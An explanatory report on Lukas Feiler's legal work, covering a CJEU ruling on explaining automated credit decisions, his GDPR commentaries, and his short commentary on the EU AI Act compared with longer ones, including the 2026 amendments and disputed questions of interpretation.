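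The CJEU said more about the required explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case that Baker McKenzie does not list among Feiler's matters. The Court decided it on 27 February 2025, the same day as the Tyrol case. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how.

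A complicated formula does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company could instead show how different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell a customer that they would have passed the check with two fewer late payments. A claimant may therefore be entitled to a useful explanation but not to the algorithm.

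The judgment also covers trade secrets, as the Bavarian data protection commissioner notes in a summary (Datenschutz Bayern, 2025). A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the claimant's. Money laundering is a harder case than credit scoring because criminals could use a detailed explanation to avoid detection. EU law also generally prohibits a bank from telling customers that it has reported them for suspected money laundering, so even an explanation without trade secrets could reveal too much.

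## The commentaries on the GDPR and the AI Act

Many of the disputes Feiler handles concern the GDPR, which was also the subject of his first commentary. Feiler and Forgó's *EU-Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2016) is a 420-page German short commentary that came out well before the GDPR applied. A library record titled *EU-DSGVO* (2017) almost certainly describes the same book.

Nikolaus Forgó was then at Leibniz University Hannover in Germany. He is now a law professor in the University of Vienna's Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law, and he has co-written all of Feiler's commentaries on the GDPR.

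Feiler and Forgó also wrote a practical guide for companies, *Eine Praxiseinführung in die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, in which they called the GDPR one of the EU's most ambitious legislative projects of recent years. They thought it had made national data protection laws largely obsolete, "at least in principle". The GDPR does leave some choices to national law, including the one at issue in the Tyrol vaccination case. Their *EU-DSGVO und DSG* (2022) covers both the GDPR and the Austrian Data Protection Act, and at 658 pages it is much longer than their first commentary.

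Their English commentary on the GDPR is shorter. The first edition, from 2018, has 333 pages and is by Feiler, Forgó and Michaela Weigl. The second, from 2021, has 343 pages and lists Michaela Nebel, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, instead of Weigl. The University of Vienna's catalogue entry for the first edition lists the authors from outside the university under Baker McKenzie in Vienna. Weigl and Nebel are therefore probably the same person, but neither the catalogue nor the publisher confirms this.

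### How the AI Act works

The AI Act has more in common with product safety law than with the GDPR. A company's duties depend mainly on what its AI system is for and how much harm the system could do.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act prohibits, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for photos to build facial recognition databases. The ninth covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit images of people who have not consented. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, counts the ninth as two bans.

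High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. Many are standalone systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps a bank decide who gets a loan. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

A company that sells software for sorting job applications will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and design the software so that a person can oversee it. Before selling the software, the company must assess whether it meets these requirements, declare that it does, attach the CE marking and register the software in an EU database. If the company follows the official European standards, authorities must presume that the software meets the requirements those standards cover. An employer that uses the software is a "deployer" and has lighter duties.

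Some transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. For example, users must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and companies that provide image or text generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Providers must document how they built a model and give information about it to companies that build products on it. If a model poses a "systemic risk", as mainly the most powerful ones do, its provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers.

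These rules apply in stages, and the EU has already changed the timetable. The amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start six days later, but the National Law Review reported that they had been postponed by 16 months. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the transparency duties still started in August 2026.

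| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but with a marking deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI-generated abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |
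| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### A short commentary among long ones

Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2025) kept the format of their GDPR book for *The EU AI Act: A Commentary*. It opens with an overview of the Act, then goes through each article and then the 13 annexes.

The overview takes up 38 pages, according to the table of contents from the publisher, Globe Law and Business. It sets out separate duties for providers, importers, distributors, deployers and authorised representatives, who act in the EU for providers based elsewhere, so a company can look up its own role instead of searching the Act's 113 articles. The overview suits businesses new to the Act, while lawyers and judges are more likely to need the second part.

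That part covers the articles in about 370 pages, or just over three pages each, including the text of the law. The authors give 40 pages to Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions, and 22 to the prohibited practices. The overview has at most three pages on liability and lawsuits by private individuals. The Act gives individuals few rights, although they can complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision.

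Other commentaries are at least twice as long. Forgó co-edited one of them, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, with Pehlivan and Valcke, and it has more than 80 contributors from universities, law firms, courts and EU institutions.

| Commentary | Published | Authors | Pages | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feiler and colleagues | October 2025 | 3 | 501 | English |
| Forgó and colleagues | November 2024 | More than 80 | More than 1,000 | English |
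| Wendehorst and Martini | September 2024 | Several, under two editors | 1,178 | German |
| Zankl | January 2025 | 23 | 1,112 | German |

The difference in length is clearest in the commentary on individual articles. The 2024 volume that Forgó co-edited has 88 pages on prohibited practices, four times as many as his book with Feiler and Nebel. *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* (2024), a chapter in the co-edited volume by Thomas Binder and Iris Eisenberger, has 18 pages, while the book with Feiler and Nebel has four on the same article. Page sizes and layouts may differ, but a lawyer with a difficult question about either subject will probably find more in the longer book.

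The definitions are an exception, with 38 pages in the 2024 volume and 40 in the 2025 one. Feiler and Beat König wrote the 2024 chapter on them, so a judge who finds the same reading of a definition in both books may not have found two independent opinions.

Both German commentaries are also aimed at practitioners. Wendehorst and Martini's *KI-VO* (2024) covers the Act's links to other laws, including the GDPR. Zankl's *KI-VO* (2025) adds diagrams and practical tips. Its authors include a Supreme Court judge, officials from the Austrian data protection authority and an employee of Microsoft. Wolfgang Zankl is a professor at Sigmund Freud University Vienna, where Feiler also lectures.

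Feiler and one of his two co-authors on *The EU AI Act* work for a firm that represents large technology companies, which might concern some readers. Such ties are common in the field. Most of Zankl's contributors work for law firms or companies, including four at Wolf Theiss, Feiler's former employer. Finck, a law professor at the University of Tübingen, is the sole author of an alternative, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its introduction also covers the Act's history, the theory of regulation and geopolitics, whereas Feiler and his co-authors use theirs to explain who has to do what.

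The main advantage of *The EU AI Act* over the three longer books in the table is that it could take into account the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system. The longer books had already come out by then.

There is little evidence yet of the influence of Feiler and colleagues' commentary. The Austrian bookseller Thalia lists no customer reviews of it, but lawyers rarely review books there. Citations in judgments would be a better measure, but they will take time because most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

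### Disputed questions

The publisher's description and table of contents do not explain how the authors resolve disputed questions, so readers need the book itself, which is sold in hardback and as a copy-protected e-book. Three questions are especially important for companies working out whether the Act applies to them and what it requires.

The first is what counts as an AI system, since nearly none of the Act applies to software outside the definition. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". *What is an AI system?*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, divides the definition into seven elements, of which inference is the hardest to apply.

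Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines link inference to producing output without relying only on rules that people wrote. If a bank employee writes a rule that rejects anyone with three missed payments, software that only follows that rule would not be an AI system. Software that the bank trains on past loans to find out which customers are likely to default does infer how to assess them.

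The guidelines also focus more on how developers build a system than on what it does once in use. A finished credit-scoring model that simply applies a fixed formula can therefore still be an AI system if developers used machine learning to produce the formula.

Lawyers and researchers have criticised this test. Reed Smith, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, complains that the guidelines are not practical enough for companies to assess their own software with certainty. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, argue that the test itself remains vague when applied to real examples. If they are right, better guidelines would not be enough. The guidelines are not binding, so the CJEU will have the final say.

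A second question is who counts as the provider, the company with the heaviest duties. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A hospital can therefore be the provider without having written any code, if it hires a software company to build a system for prioritising emergency patients and then uses it under the hospital's name.

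It is less clear how much a customer must contribute before it "has" a system developed. A hospital that orders an entirely new system plainly does, but one that asks for a few changes to a standard product may not. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) says the phrase needs careful interpretation.

Under Article 25, a company can also become a provider later by putting its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants could take on a provider's duties.

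A broad reading of these rules would move duties from software suppliers to their customers. That might benefit the large technology companies Feiler represents, but in his 2011 thesis he wanted software manufacturers to bear more of the risk. Readers can't reliably infer how he interprets the Act from his clients' interests or his early research.

The third question is how the Act fits with the GDPR. To check whether hiring software disadvantages an ethnic minority, a developer needs to know which applicants belong to it. But the GDPR normally prohibits using data about ethnic origin. Article 10 of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, if they strictly needed the data to detect and correct bias and could not use artificial or anonymous data instead.

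Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus widened the legal basis for this kind of check. The change lets more developers look for discrimination, but it may also increase the number of companies holding sensitive data that someone could steal.

### Using the book after the 2026 amendments

The commentary came out about three weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It therefore covers the Act as it stood before the amendments, and its timetable, now out of date, has the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems starting in August 2026.

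Dates are easy to check elsewhere, but changes to the rules are harder to spot because the commentary on an amended article may still be partly correct. Article 5 now contains prohibitions added since October 2025. The wider legal basis for detecting bias affects the commentary on Article 10, and the AI Office's larger role in enforcement affects the parts of the book on supervision. White & Case also mentions easier requirements for certain categories of business, so a company should check whether it qualifies before following the book's list of duties.

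Some provisions have gained new guidance since the authors finished the book, even though their main content is the same. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on the transparency duties. According to COBALT, there is also a voluntary code of practice for marking AI-generated content.

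The three longer books in the table are older, so they have the same problem. Readers can still use any of these commentaries to understand the Act's structure and its unchanged provisions, but they should first compare the article they need with the current text of the law.

### Feiler's opinion of the Act

Feiler's opinion of the Act as policy is harder to establish than his expertise in it. His profile on Global Compliance News covers his cases, books and teaching, but not his views on the risks of AI or on whether the EU was right to regulate it. The abstract of Feiler and colleagues' commentary comes closer, calling it "less clear" whether and to what extent the law can and should respond to the changes AI brings. But publishers use such texts to sell books, and this one introduces the subject without answering the question.

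His other work does not settle the matter either. Feiler has objected to separate national rules for online platforms, and the AI Act avoids that problem by setting common rules for the whole EU. But he could prefer one European law to 27 national ones and still think the AI Act demands too much or too little of companies.
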